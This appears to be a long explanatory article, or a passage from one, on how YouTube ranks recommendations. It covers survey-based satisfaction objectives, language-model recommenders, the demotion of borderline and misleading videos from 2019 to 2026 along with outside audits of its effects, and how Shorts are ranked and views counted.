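The estimate is imperfect because people who leave differ from people who click. Someone who leaves because it is bedtime watches nothing more, no matter what the list contained. If the model can't detect that reason, such people lower the baseline and make clicks appear to add more than they do.

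### Better for the page, worse for the site

Wu and colleagues tested the parts of the system in experiments that lasted on the order of a week. The metric covers the whole of YouTube:

| Change | Effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the old formula with click-through rate × lift | +0.21% | +0.04% to +0.38% |
| Replace click-through rate with the click fraction | +0.66% | +0.60% to +0.72% |
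| Count leaving as zero | −0.46% | −0.49% to −0.43% |
| Predict the rewards for clicking and leaving separately, then subtract | −0.12% | −0.18% to −0.06% |

The first two were launches. The others removed or replaced a part of the finished system to see what it contributed.

The experiment in the third row also had a good result. When the engineers counted leaving as zero, satisfaction from suggestions on the watch page, the page with the playing video, rose by 0.2% (with an interval of 0.14% to 0.26%), but the result across YouTube was a drop more than twice as large. A team responsible only for the watch page would have seen a clear improvement and had good reason to launch the change.

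The paper doesn't break down the overall fall of 0.46%, so what happened outside the watch page can only be illustrated. If the watch page's suggestions account for half of the site's total, and that half rose by 0.2%, the other half must have fallen by about 1.1%. The watch page got more clicks or more valuable ones, but the losses on the home page and in search were larger than that gain.

Both versions used the same measure of satisfaction, and the fault came from where they counted it. Even a perfect survey would not have prevented the fault, because viewers could have been happy with each suggestion they clicked. People usually complain about a different problem with proxies, which is that engineers measure the wrong thing, such as clicks instead of satisfaction.

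A week is probably also too short to show whether viewers are slowly tiring of the site. The paper's title mentions "long-term user satisfaction", and the function does count later rewards, but none of these results comes from following viewers for months.

### Minimums instead of weights

Satisfaction is the main objective of the Learned Ranking Function, but YouTube has others, which Wu and colleagues do not name. They set up the problem as:

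maximize J₁, subject to Jₖ ≥ βₖ for every other objective k

J₁ is the total satisfaction reward over time, and each β is a minimum for another total. To rank videos, the system still uses a weighted sum of the lifts for the different objectives. The weights were fixed at first, which caused problems whenever engineers changed another part of the system. For example, if a redesigned model's predictions for a secondary objective vary more from video to video, the same weight has a bigger effect on the order.

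The system now sets the weights automatically. Occasionally it moves a random candidate to the top of a viewer's list and records the response. From these records, it calculates the correlation between the combined score and each secondary reward. It then looks for the weights that change the satisfaction ranking least while keeping each of these correlations above a minimum. The same change to a model's design moved one secondary metric by 13.15% before this method was introduced and by 1.46% afterward.

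In 2019, Zhao and colleagues chose by hand how much a secondary objective counted in the ranking. Engineers still make a similar choice, but they now set the minimum level of that objective that YouTube must keep, with the help of live experiments. If ranking by satisfaction already meets the minimum, the secondary objective gets a weight of zero and has no effect. Otherwise, the system gives up some satisfaction to reach the minimum. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, or whether watch time is one of the protected objectives.

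### Recommenders built from language models

For the generator in *PLUM*, which YouTube built from Gemini, He and colleagues wrote the training error as:

L = −Σ r(viewer, video) × log P(video's code | viewer's history)

The sum runs over clicked videos, and r is the handcrafted score for each click. Because training takes a lot of computation, the engineers kept each click with a probability equal to its score instead of weighting it by the score. Suppose 1,000 clicks led to satisfying viewing and have a score of 0.8, while another 1,000 led to quick exits and have a score of 0.1. The training data would include about 800 of the first and 100 of the second, all with equal weight. The model learns to imitate clicks from a sample in which high-scoring ones are overrepresented, and it never predicts a rating.

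The model therefore favors videos in proportion to both their past clicks and their scores. A video that the old system seldom showed is at a disadvantage, as in Chen and colleagues' simulation without the off-policy correction. The training error in *PLUM* contains no such correction.

In live use, however, the new generator's recommendations went beyond a few popular videos. Among long videos, 95% of its impressions were spread over 2.6 times as many different videos as the older generator's. This may be partly because similar videos have similar codes, so what the model learns from a popular video also helps it find an obscure one. The engineers had also trained the codes to be similar for videos that people often watch together, which is the pattern the co-visitation counts of 2010 measured.

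Before learning to recommend, the model went through an extra stage of training on about 260 billion tokens, the small units into which language models divide their data. Half of the examples were viewing histories, which included how long each person had watched and what share of the video that was. The other half linked the codes to titles, captions and topics. To find out what each stage contributed, the engineers checked how often the video a person watched next was among the model's ten best guesses:

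| Starting point | Without the extra stage | With the extra stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random numbers | 19% | 27% |
| Gemini | 23% | 28% |

Gemini's general knowledge helped, but it added only one percentage point after the extra stage. Most of the gain came from YouTube's own data. As with the offline tests of 2016, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean people enjoyed the videos more.

In the live test, He and colleagues added the new generator's candidates to the existing pool. In the control group, they gave the best older generator the same number of extra places, so the reported gains, including the 0.06% rise in satisfaction for long videos, did not come merely from having more candidates. The new generator learned from about 250 million examples a day, compared with several billion for the older one, and training it took less than 55% as much computation.

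*PLUM* covers only candidate generation and leaves ranking to future work. Netflix has already used a language model for ranking. *GenRec* (2026) describes a ranker that reads a member's viewing history and situation as text. Netflix trained it on labels and rewards meant to reflect both long-term satisfaction and business requirements. In a large A/B test, it performed better than the existing ranker did, while using far fewer labeled examples and inputs.

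In Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper, software agents help design YouTube's models, including what the models learn from, but people still choose the live metrics used to decide which changes to keep.

### Training on the answers directly

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has tried ranking videos without a separate satisfaction model in the reward. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker that learns from survey answers as they arrive.

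The survey asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets viewers answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. It appears below the video after someone watches for seven seconds or reaches the halfway point. Kuaishou shows it on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those viewers respond. That is at most one answer for every 10,000 views, so responses are at least as scarce as Google's engineers described.

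The engineers gave the survey its own small part of the network to keep ordinary clicks and watches from outweighing these answers. This part learns from pairs of videos to give higher scores to those with better answers. Only the main ranking scores decide what viewers see, so a further step pushes those scores toward the same preferences. The step adapts direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on people's choices between two responses.

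Li and colleagues checked the survey against people's behavior. People who said they were satisfied with a video interacted with it more than they usually did, and dissatisfied people interacted less. This is reassuring, but a survey that always agreed with behavior would add no new information.

Kuaishou also surveys viewers much sooner than YouTube, which waits until the next day, according to Goodrow. Kuaishou asks people how they feel in the middle of a video, when some have watched only seven seconds of it.

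In a seven-day test on two parts of Kuaishou, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time also rose, by 0.56% and 0.46%. Because satisfaction and watch time both rose, the test does not show how much viewing Kuaishou would give up for more satisfied viewers.

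## Demoting borderline content, 2019 to 2026

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would demote flat-earth videos and other misleading or borderline content, even when they score well with viewers. Its satisfaction surveys can't filter out this content, since people may be very satisfied with a false video.

The surveys also don't measure what happens to other people when a viewer believes a false claim. In YouTube's *Inside Responsibility* in 2022, Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer, recalled that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a theory that 5G towers spread the disease led people in Britain to burn down cell towers. A better survey wouldn't have helped, because YouTube surveys a video's viewers rather than the people who live near the towers.

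Thompson (2020), in *YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories*, a WIRED article that VideoNuze reposted, traces the policy of demoting borderline content to the mass shooting in Las Vegas in October 2017. Geoff Samek, a product manager, started work at YouTube twelve hours after the attack and spent several days trying to find and delete hoax videos about it. Three days after the shooting, YouTube was still recommending some of them. By early 2018, its executives had decided to act against misleading videos that didn't break its rules. Johanna Wright, a vice-president of product management, told Thompson that "some people were watching things that we weren't happy with them watching", which suggests that the company meant to overrule its viewers.

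### The announcement and the rollout

YouTube announced on January 25, 2019, that it would recommend borderline content less, according to Tubefilter (2019). Its three examples were videos promoting a phony cure for a serious illness, videos claiming the earth is flat, and videos making blatantly false claims about events such as 9/11.

The rule covers borderline content and harmful misinformation. YouTube defines the first as videos that come close to breaking its Community Guidelines, and the second as videos that promote unsubstantiated conspiracy theories or inaccurate information, whether or not the uploader means to deceive. A flat-earth video can count as harmful misinformation without coming close to breaking a rule on violence or hate. YouTube's figures usually combine the two, and its staff often call both "borderline".

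YouTube said that demoted videos could still appear in search results and in recommendations to people who subscribe to the channel. In his 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow wrote that the company doesn't remove these videos because misinformation changes quickly and often lacks the clear consensus that exists about terrorism or child safety.

At first the change affected a very small set of videos in the United States. By December 2019, YouTube had extended it to Britain, Ireland, South Africa and other English-language markets, and had begun introducing it in Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico and Spain. By March 2021 it had reached every market where YouTube operates, according to the company's leaflet for viewers.

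### How a video gets its label

YouTube pays outside evaluators to watch videos and judge them. They are separate from the reviewers who remove videos for breaking the rules, and they train with the same public guidelines that Google uses for search results, according to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*. Those guidelines are mainly about judging web pages. For borderline videos, YouTube's staff wrote a more specific form with about three dozen questions, which they showed to Thompson on a screen. He could take notes but could not keep a copy, so the form used to label the videos is not public.

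One question is whether a video appears to encourage harmful or risky behavior, with boxes to tick for particular kinds, such as videos that promote anorexia. Another is whether the video is intolerant of a group, with a follow-up on whether it is satire. A third is whether it is "inaccurate, misleading, or deceptive", with categories including urban legends, unsubstantiated conspiracy theories and claims that contradict expert consensus. Goodrow told Thompson that people disagree when asked only whether something is harmful misinformation, and agree more when the questions are concrete.

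An evaluator spends about five minutes on each video, besides the time spent watching it. Up to nine evaluators rate each video, and doctors rate those on medical subjects. If the evaluators are too divided, the video usually doesn't get the borderline label. Woojin Kim, another vice-president, said this often happens with contentious political topics.

The evaluators rated tens of thousands of videos, a tiny part of the catalogue. To cover the rest, YouTube trained a classifier, a model that predicts the evaluators' judgment from a video's title, description, transcript and comments. The footage was often not very useful, since much misinformation consists of somebody talking to a camera.

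The classifier also uses co-watches, the videos that people typically watch before or after a given video. Suppose National Geographic posts a video called "Round Earth vs. Flat Earth". Its words are similar to those of a flat-earth video, but its viewers are likely to go on to a talk by an astrophysicist, while the flat-earth video's viewers may go on to a rant about the CIA. The 2010 recommender used much the same information to find related videos. The risk is that a careful video refuting a conspiracy theory could get a bad score if believers watch it too.

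### What the label does to the ranking

Goodrow wrote in 2021 that "any video classified borderline is demoted in recommendations". Thompson's account is less absolute. He reported that the classifier scores each video on how likely it is to be borderline, and that the recommender uses the score as one of many signals.

The difference matters most for a conspiracy theory's keenest viewers. In this invented example, the ranking system multiplies a flat-earth video's score by 0.3 and compares it with the best alternative:

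| | Curious viewer | Flat-earth enthusiast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat-earth video before demotion | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Flat-earth video after demotion | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Best alternative | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With this penalty, the video no longer ranks first for the curious viewer but still ranks first for the enthusiast. A stronger penalty would move it out of first place for both. YouTube has not published the formula, so outsiders don't know which case is closer to what it does, or whether that varies by topic.

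The penalty seems to have been severe for flat-earth videos. Mark Sargent, who had posted more than 1,600 of them, told Thompson that he almost stopped getting new viewers in January 2019, and that other flat-earthers reported the same. Sargent has a grievance against YouTube, but the timing he describes matches the start of the demotions.

YouTube also promotes what it calls authoritative sources. Evaluators consider whether a video delivers what it promises, the expertise its aim requires, and the reputation of the speaker and channel. Goodrow wrote that the higher a video scores, the more YouTube promotes it, though only for news and information. The company had favored established news outlets in search and in the panel beside a playing video since 2017. In December 2019, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that for news topics such as Brexit, an average of 93%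 of the top ten search results came from high-authority channels. Because YouTube decides which channels have high authority, this figure shows that the ranking follows its ratings but is not evidence that the ratings are right.

Promotion also fails when the recommender has no trustworthy video to promote. After a natural disaster, for example, rumors can spread before any trusted outlet has made a video. Mohan called these gaps "data voids".

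### What YouTube's numbers measure

YouTube has published several small percentages and one large one, and it is easy to confuse them:

| Figure | What it measures | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1% (January 2019) | Videos the change would apply to | All videos on YouTube |
| A fraction of 1% (December 2019) | Viewing of borderline videos in the US, however people found them | All US viewing |
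| 70% fall (2019) | US watch time on borderline videos from recommendations of channels that the viewer didn't subscribe to | The same quantity in January 2019 |
| "Significantly below 1%" (2020 onward) | Viewing of borderline videos that comes from recommendations | Usually not stated |
| Below 0.5% (a goal) | Views of borderline videos that come from recommendations | All views on YouTube |

The 70% figure compares a 28-day average, from September 17 to October 14, 2019, with January of that year. It covers only viewing that came from recommendations of channels people didn't subscribe to. If Americans watched 100 hours of borderline videos in January, 40 from those recommendations and 60 from subscriptions, searches and links, a 70% fall would cut the 40 hours to 12. Total viewing would fall by 28%, to 72 hours, and by less if some people searched for videos YouTube no longer suggested.

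YouTube launched more than 30 changes over those months and did not report a comparison group that kept the old recommendations. It also began enforcing a stricter policy on hate in June 2019, as Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) announced. Deleted videos collect no watch time, so removals could account for part of the fall.

The harder problem is that YouTube relies on its own evaluators and classifiers to label videos as borderline. The company has not said whether it used the same classifier to demote videos and to measure the result. If it did, the figure leaves out any borderline videos the classifier missed. Suppose people watch 100 hours of recommended borderline videos, and the classifier catches the videos that account for 70 of those hours. If demotion cuts those 70 hours to 21, YouTube reports a fall of 70%. But the other 30 hours are unchanged, so the total is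 51 hours and the true fall is 49%.

In a tweet quoted by Tubefilter, Kevin Roose asked why YouTube would have cut these recommendations by 70% if it hadn't been making them. The drop does show that YouTube had been making them, but not how many, since a 70% drop can start from a high level or a low one.

"Significantly below 1%" most likely means a share of all viewing on YouTube, but the figure has caused confusion. Tubefilter took it to mean that under 1% of the views on borderline videos come from recommendations. Lokmat Times' *YouTube recommendation of misinformation below 1%* (2020) described it as a share of the content available on the platform. Goodrow gave the figure in 2021 without saying what it was a share of, but his post makes Tubefilter's reading unlikely. He wrote that borderline videos get "most" of their views from sources other than recommendations of unsubscribed channels,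 and he would probably have used a stronger word than "most" if the share were over 99%.

Goodrow defined the goal as keeping recommendation-driven views of borderline videos below 0.5% of overall views. Later versions of the goal, including YouTube's from June 2025, cover only recommendations of channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to and omit the words "of overall views".

The goal of 0.5% may not have been demanding. Suppose borderline videos made up 0.6% of all viewing in late 2019, including 0.12 percentage points from recommendations of channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. If that was the level after a 70% fall, such recommendations would have supplied 0.4% of viewing in January 2019, already under the goal before YouTube demoted anything. But half a percent of YouTube is still a lot of video. It would be five million of the billion hours a day that people were watching by 2016.

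### Recommendations before and after the change

Only one of the main audits covers the periods before and after January 2019. For *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*, Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid trained their own classifier to recognize conspiracy videos and applied it to the recommendations that followed videos from more than a thousand popular informational channels. According to Thompson, their program ran daily for 15 months. At the peak in 2018, nearly one recommendation in ten was a conspiracy video. The share began to fall significantly in early 2019, and by early 2020 it was 40% below the peak.

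Before the change, ten channels had supplied 20% of the conspiracy recommendations. One belonged to David Icke, who claims that reptilians live among us. Afterward, Farid said, recommendations of these channels "basically went to zero". If they also supplied 20% at the peak, they account for half of the total decline, because of every 100 conspiracy recommendations at the peak, their 20 disappeared and the other 80 fell to 60. YouTube seems to have been much more effective at reducing recommendations of a few notorious channels than of the rest.

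The 40% and YouTube's 70% can both be right, because Farid's team counted recommendations while YouTube counted minutes watched, and the two used different definitions and starting dates. The researchers' program also had no viewing history, so it could not show what YouTube recommended to people who already watched conspiracy videos. YouTube objected that the study did not reflect how its recommendations work or how people watch. Still, the timing of the fall is good outside evidence that the change had an effect. A year after the change, the New York Times' *Can YouTube Quiet Its Conspiracy Theorists?* similarly concluded that YouTube was recommending far fewer conspiracy videos but that progress was uneven.

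Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev's study of 816 political channels, mentioned earlier, also supports this. In Thompson's summary, most of the recommendation traffic from conspiracy channels, and from much of the reactionary right, was now going to commercial right-wing channels, above all Fox News.

During the first weeks of the pandemic, Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues studied what YouTube still recommended under the rule. Every day from March 7 to April 22, 2020, they collected 20 search results for each of "coronavirus", "feminism" and "beauty", then followed the top five suggestions from each video for three steps. That gave up to 3,100 recommended videos a day for each word. They found that YouTube boosted authoritative outlets but still recommended misleading and controversial videos. They had no data from before 2019 for comparison, and their requests came from an Australian IP address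 without any user's history.

### What real viewers saw

To include people's histories, the Brookings study recruited 527 YouTube users in the fall of 2020 and had them install a browser extension. Each person started from one of 25 videos and clicked through 20 recommendations, always taking the one in an assigned position, such as the third. The recommendations were therefore personalized, but participants did not choose which ones to follow. The study estimated each video's politics with a model trained on which political Reddit forums shared which videos.

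The recommendations shown to liberals and conservatives drifted apart slightly but still overlapped a great deal. Everyone's recommendations also moved a little to the right. The study can't show whether the algorithm favored conservative videos or YouTube had more of them.

Fourteen people, about 3%, ended up in what the researchers called a rabbit hole. They defined this as a set of recommendations that was narrow and more extreme than 95% of all the recommendations in the study. Because the second condition is relative, some recommendations would meet it even on a site with only mild videos. With so few cases, the true share among similar users could plausibly range from about 1.6% to 4.4%. The design also leaves out people who, given a free choice, would pick the most extreme suggestion every time.

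*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys of 1,181 Americans with records of their own browsing in 2020. A small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist and milder "alternative" channels. Many of them subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw or followed recommendations for these channels.

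This is what one would expect if the demotion worked and the exemption for subscribers mattered. But the data begin after the change, so someone who subscribed in 2017 because of a recommendation would appear in 2020 to have sought the channel out.

### Bots with a history

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 automated accounts in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They gave each account a political leaning through the videos it watched, then had it follow recommendations. As the accounts followed more recommendations, a growing share of the videos came from channels the researchers classed as problematic, including Alt-right, conspiracy and QAnon channels, but the videos did not become meaningfully more extreme. The increase in problematic channels was largest for accounts on the far right of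 the researchers' political scale.

The share of problematic recommendations never exceeded 2.5%, yet 36% of the accounts encountered at least one, as did 40% of the accounts furthest to the right. A small share can reach this many accounts because each account sees many recommendations. If each recommendation independently has a 1% chance of being problematic, a viewer who sees 45 recommendations has a 36% chance of seeing at least one that is problematic.

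In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues had bots watch the same videos from a real person's history. One bot then continued with what that person actually watched next, while others chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the real people did, and the difference was greatest for the most partisan viewers. When a partisan bot switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside the player stopped reflecting its earlier viewing after about 30 videos, while those on the home page took longer to change.

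The comparison is better designed than a simple audit, but the real person's viewing, like the earlier browsing records, includes recommendations they accepted. The bots show that the recommender offers milder videos than partisans choose, but they don't show what partisans would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations change people's minds. They built an imitation of YouTube and altered the site's real recommendations to give some participants a balanced list and others a slanted one. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the slanted lists had little effect on opinions about policy. But the exposure was short and the experiments covered ordinary political issues, so the result provides little evidence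 about the effect of two years of conspiracy videos.

### Why the audits disagree

Haroon's team found that the recommender led right-wing accounts toward problematic channels, and Hosseinmardi's found that it moderated partisans. Much of the conflict comes from what each study used as a baseline:

| Audit | Who received the recommendations | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brookings | Real users clicking in a fixed position | Earlier steps in the same chain |
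| Chen, Nyhan and colleagues | Real users choosing freely | Other users, with and without subscriptions |
| Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues | Bots with a political leaning | Earlier steps in the same chain |
| Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues | Bots with real people's histories | What those people watched next |

If a recommender took 2% of its suggestions from problematic channels, it would have a moderating influence on a viewer who would otherwise spend 30% of her time on them, but it would introduce them to a viewer who would otherwise spend none. Both findings could therefore describe the same system.

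The Brookings study found that even self-described conservatives drifted right, which is harder to reconcile with the bot study. A recommender that pulled everyone toward a point slightly right of center would move liberals to the right and strong right-wing partisans to the left. The conservatives in the Brookings study may have been milder than the heavy partisans in the bot study, or the two studies' scales may measure different things.

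Partisan videos also differ from borderline ones, since a harsh attack on a politician can be accurate and a video promoting a miracle cure may be apolitical. None of these audits used YouTube's borderline labels, because YouTube has not released them. The studies after 2019 indicate that the current system is unlikely to lead large numbers of people to extremes. They can't show how much the demotion contributed to this, because none of them measured personalized recommendations before it.

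### Objections to the rule

NewsBusters, a conservative media-watch site, objected in *YouTube Made 30 Changes to Lower 'Borderline' Video Views by 70 Percent* (2019) that YouTube calls itself an open platform but restricts videos that obey its rules. Gizmodo asked who defines "borderline". YouTube says outside evaluators from many backgrounds do, using public guidelines. This answers the criticism that the decisions are arbitrary better than the criticism that a private company controls them, because YouTube hires the evaluators, writes the questions and decides how to use their scores.

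YouTube usually doesn't demote a video when evaluators disagree about it. This protects legitimate political argument, but it also makes the rule weakest against false claims that many people believe, since evaluators are most likely to disagree about those, and strongest against flat-earth videos, which persuade few people.

Because borderline videos are rare, even a good classifier can wrongly demote many others. If 5,000 of a million videos are borderline, in line with YouTube's "less than one percent", a classifier that catches 90% of them finds 4,500. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 995,000, it demotes another 9,950 videos, and more than two-thirds of the demoted videos are not borderline. To reduce that share to a tenth, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 of the videos that are not borderline. YouTube has not published its error rates.

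The evaluators can also make mistakes. Before the demotion began, BuzzFeed News talked to ten current and former raters who helped train YouTube's search software. Their guidelines were confusing and sometimes contradictory, though YouTube may have improved them since. YouTube's *Our Policies* describes a notice and an appeal process for creators when YouTube removes a video, but not when it demotes one. A creator who loses recommendations may not know whether the classifier made an error or the audience lost interest.

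Other critics think the rule does too little. Subscribers still get the videos, and anyone with a link can watch them. In August 2020, an Infowars contributor's 90-minute film about a plot against Donald Trump got more than a million views in the day before YouTube removed it, helped by over 53,000 shares on Facebook. Mohan wrote in 2022 that YouTube had considered disabling the share button on demoted videos or breaking links to them. He was reluctant because sharing a link is an active choice, and because researchers and reporters sometimes need to embed such videos.

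The classifier also struggles with new theories because it has few examples to learn from, whereas flat-earthers had posted videos for years. During the pandemic, YouTube's engineers updated the classifier at least once a week. Even so, a video calling Anthony Fauci a criminal got almost seven million views in two weeks before YouTube took it down. Mohan added that what counts as borderline varies between cultures, which makes the evaluators' guidelines hard to apply across more than 100 countries.

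### Looser rules, 2024 to 2026

YouTube demotes videos that come close to breaking its Community Guidelines, so changing the guidelines can change which videos it demotes. It has since relaxed several of these rules. In June 2023, it stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election, and by the end of 2024 it had retired its separate rules on COVID-19.

YouTube also changed how moderators apply its remaining rules. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that YouTube had told moderators in December 2024 to leave up more videos on subjects of public interest, such as elections, race and immigration. Such a video could stay up if no more than half of it broke the rules, up from a quarter.

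In September 2025, lawyers for Alphabet, Google's parent company, told the House Judiciary Committee that YouTube would let creators return if it had banned them for repeatedly breaking COVID-19 or election rules that no longer existed. The following month, YouTube opened a pilot program that let banned creators ask to start a new channel. A new channel has no subscribers, so at first it doesn't benefit from the exemption for subscribers and depends on search, links and ordinary recommendations.

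None of these steps ended the demotion, but videos that moderators would once have deleted now stay on the site, and only the recommender limits their audience. Where YouTube has dropped a rule altogether, it can no longer demote a video for coming close to breaking that rule, only for falling into the second category, harmful misinformation. YouTube has not said whether its evaluators' questions changed along with the rules.

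Public evidence that YouTube still demotes borderline content is decent up to 2025 and thin afterward. In June 2025, YouTube's explanation of misinformation still said that its systems "do not proactively recommend" such content. But it also listed a COVID-19 policy that the company had already retired, so it was not a reliable guide to current practice. *Does YouTube's Algorithm Reward Risky Prank Content?* (Moses, 2026) described reducing borderline material as part of YouTube's approach in March 2026. Dylan Moses used to work on the company's trust and safety team, but he was not reporting inside knowledge of the current system. By October 2026, YouTube had replaced its explanation with the more general *Our Policies*, which doesn't mention borderline content.

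The classifiers are probably still running, since YouTube has announced no end to them and still uses evaluators to train its recommendations. Outsiders can't check whether they demote as many videos as in 2019, or as heavily. Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation*, published in October 2026, describes a test in which two fact-checking groups reported more than 300 French and Spanish videos to the two companies. YouTube never answered. That is evidence of how YouTube handles complaints, but not of how much it demotes, because it may have been demoting some of those videos all along.

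In January 2026, Mohan, by then chief executive, said YouTube would also reduce the spread of repetitive, low-quality videos made with AI by adapting its systems against spam and clickbait, according to Vesti.bg (2026), a Bulgarian news site that cited CNBC. Constantin (2026) reported in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that by June, YouTube had closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing viewer surveys to identify such videos. Creators who never show their faces complained that the crackdown penalized them too.

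## Short videos, where nobody clicks, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, YouTube introduced Shorts, vertical clips that can now last up to three minutes. In the Shorts feed, a clip starts playing as soon as it appears, and viewers who don't want it swipe to the next one. YouTube learns much less in this feed from clicks and minutes watched, the two measures it had relied on longest.

### Watching without choosing

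In *Rene's Top Five on YouTube*, YouTube's creator liaison Rene Ritchie (2024) draws on a conversation with Todd Sherman, the head of Shorts, to explain how the Shorts feed differs from the home page. On the home page, people see thumbnails and click on some of them. The Shorts feed has no thumbnails, so it has no impressions or click-through rate in the usual sense, and YouTube has to play a clip to find out whether anyone wants it. The feed accounts for 99.9% of Shorts views, according to PPC Land's *YouTube Shorts product lead discusses strategy and metrics*, which summarizes another interview with Sherman.

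Short videos play in the feed without a click, so a viewer who does nothing still adds watch time, even if the phone is lying on a table. On the home page, doing nothing counts against the suggested videos because it produces no click.

The feed also gives YouTube clearer data and more of it. Viewers may not notice a thumbnail they don't click, but a clip fills the screen. People swipe through hundreds of clips, according to ETCentric's *YouTube Unravels Shorts, Demystifying Discovery Algorithm* (2023), while the main site offers them 10 or 20 videos to choose from.

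Misleading thumbnails matter much less in the feed because viewers see the video itself immediately. Creators can instead put the bait in the video, for example by promising that something amazing happens at the end. YouTube tells creators that viewers decide in the first seconds whether to stay, especially with Shorts.

### Three clips and three winners

Watch time tells YouTube less about a short clip because a 20-second video can't hold anyone for more than 20 seconds unless they replay it. The obvious alternatives are completion, the share of the clip that people watch, and the number of people who swipe away. In this invented example, YouTube shows each of three clips to 100 people:

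| | Man falls off a ladder | Street interview | Rescuing a rusty bicycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 3 minutes |
| People who swipe away at once | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| Average time watched by the others | 9 seconds | 24 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Completion among the others | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Total minutes watched | 10.5 | 34 | 60 |

The bicycle clip ranks first by minutes watched, a measure that favors long clips. The fall ranks first by completion, which favors very short ones. The interview ranks first by how few viewers swipe away. That depends heavily on the opening, so the interview would rank first even if everyone who stayed found the rest dull.

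YouTube tells creators that it uses both absolute and relative watch time, and that relative watch time matters more for short videos, though this advice doesn't mention Shorts by name. According to PPC Land, Sherman also said that the feed groups clips of similar length to give people a consistent viewing experience. That would make completion a fairer measure, since a ten-second clip would compete mostly with other ten-second clips.

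None of these measures shows whether a clip keeps people in the feed. An hour of viewing can hold twenty three-minute clips or 360 ten-second ones, so choosing longer clips doesn't by itself increase total viewing time. To increase it, the system needs an estimate of how often people close the app after each clip. Wu and colleagues say YouTube launched the Learned Ranking Function on the watch page and the home page, then on Shorts. The function estimates the chance that a viewer leaves, but its published formula also requires the chance of a click, and Wu and colleagues don't explain what replaces the click in the feed.

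### What YouTube has said about ranking Shorts

YouTube's staff describe whether viewers swipe away as the main test of a Short. Pierce Vollucci, a product manager, said that a Short's performance depends on "whether or not people are choosing to watch and not skip" it, according to Social Media Today. YouTube shows creators how often people viewed a Short and how often they swiped it away. It labels this comparison "How many chose to view", though the views include people who simply let the clip run.

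YouTube first tries a new Short on a limited number of viewers. Creators often ask why a clip gets a few hundred or a few thousand views and then stops. Ritchie answered that these first views serve the same purpose as thumbnail impressions for a long video. If people watch the clip at least as readily as they watch the others in the feed, YouTube may show it to many more people. Otherwise it stops getting views, though it may still become popular later.

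PPC Land's summary lists other signals, including average viewing time, replays and where people stop watching. Sherman advised creators to pay more attention to these than to likes and shares. He also used the term "valued watch time", the measure based on four- and five-star ratings. YouTube includes satisfaction surveys among its main signals but says different parts of the site rely on some signals more than others. It has not published how much a survey answer counts compared with a swipe.

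In July 2026, YouTube retired the dislike button in the Shorts player, according to PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* (2026). A swipe is a poor replacement for a dislike, because someone may swipe away from a clip that is offensive, that they saw yesterday, or that has already taught them what they wanted to learn.

### Keeping Shorts out of the home page

At first, YouTube added the Shorts that people watched to the same history as their other viewing. Vollucci said that the system then learned from this history to recommend very short videos on the home page, and many viewers complained. The recommendations were reasonable given that history, but these viewers had watched the short videos in the Shorts feed and wanted something else when they opened the home page.

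YouTube therefore separated the two histories. Vollucci said that when someone discovered a channel through Shorts, the company was "not currently" using this to recommend the channel's longer videos. The Social Media Today article is undated, and the policy may have changed since.

The separation concerned what the system learned, and YouTube still places Shorts among other suggestions on the home page. According to YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results*, people can tap "Show fewer Shorts" to reduce them on pages such as the home page.

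### What counts as a view

In 2023, Sherman presented YouTube's way of counting views as better than its rivals'. Other platforms counted a view when the first frame appeared. YouTube wanted a view to "encode for your intent of watching", he said in an interview reported in Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains How Shorts Algorithm Works*, so a viewer had to stay for a certain time. YouTube kept that time secret to stop people from gaming it, and changed it as the format developed.

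YouTube stopped using this rule for its public view count on March 31, 2025. Since then, a Short has gained a view each time it starts to play or replay, with no minimum watch time. According to PPC Land's *YouTube changes how Shorts views are counted from March 31* (2025), the company said that creators who post on several platforms wanted a fuller picture of how their clips were doing. YouTube still tracks the old measure as "engaged views" and uses it to decide which creators can join its Partner Program and how much advertising money their Shorts earn.

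Under the new count, each of the three example clips has at least 100 views, because replays also count. Their engaged views are 70 for the fall, 85 for the interview and 40 for the bicycle. The public number now shows how often YouTube played a clip, but it is a poor measure of whether people wanted it.

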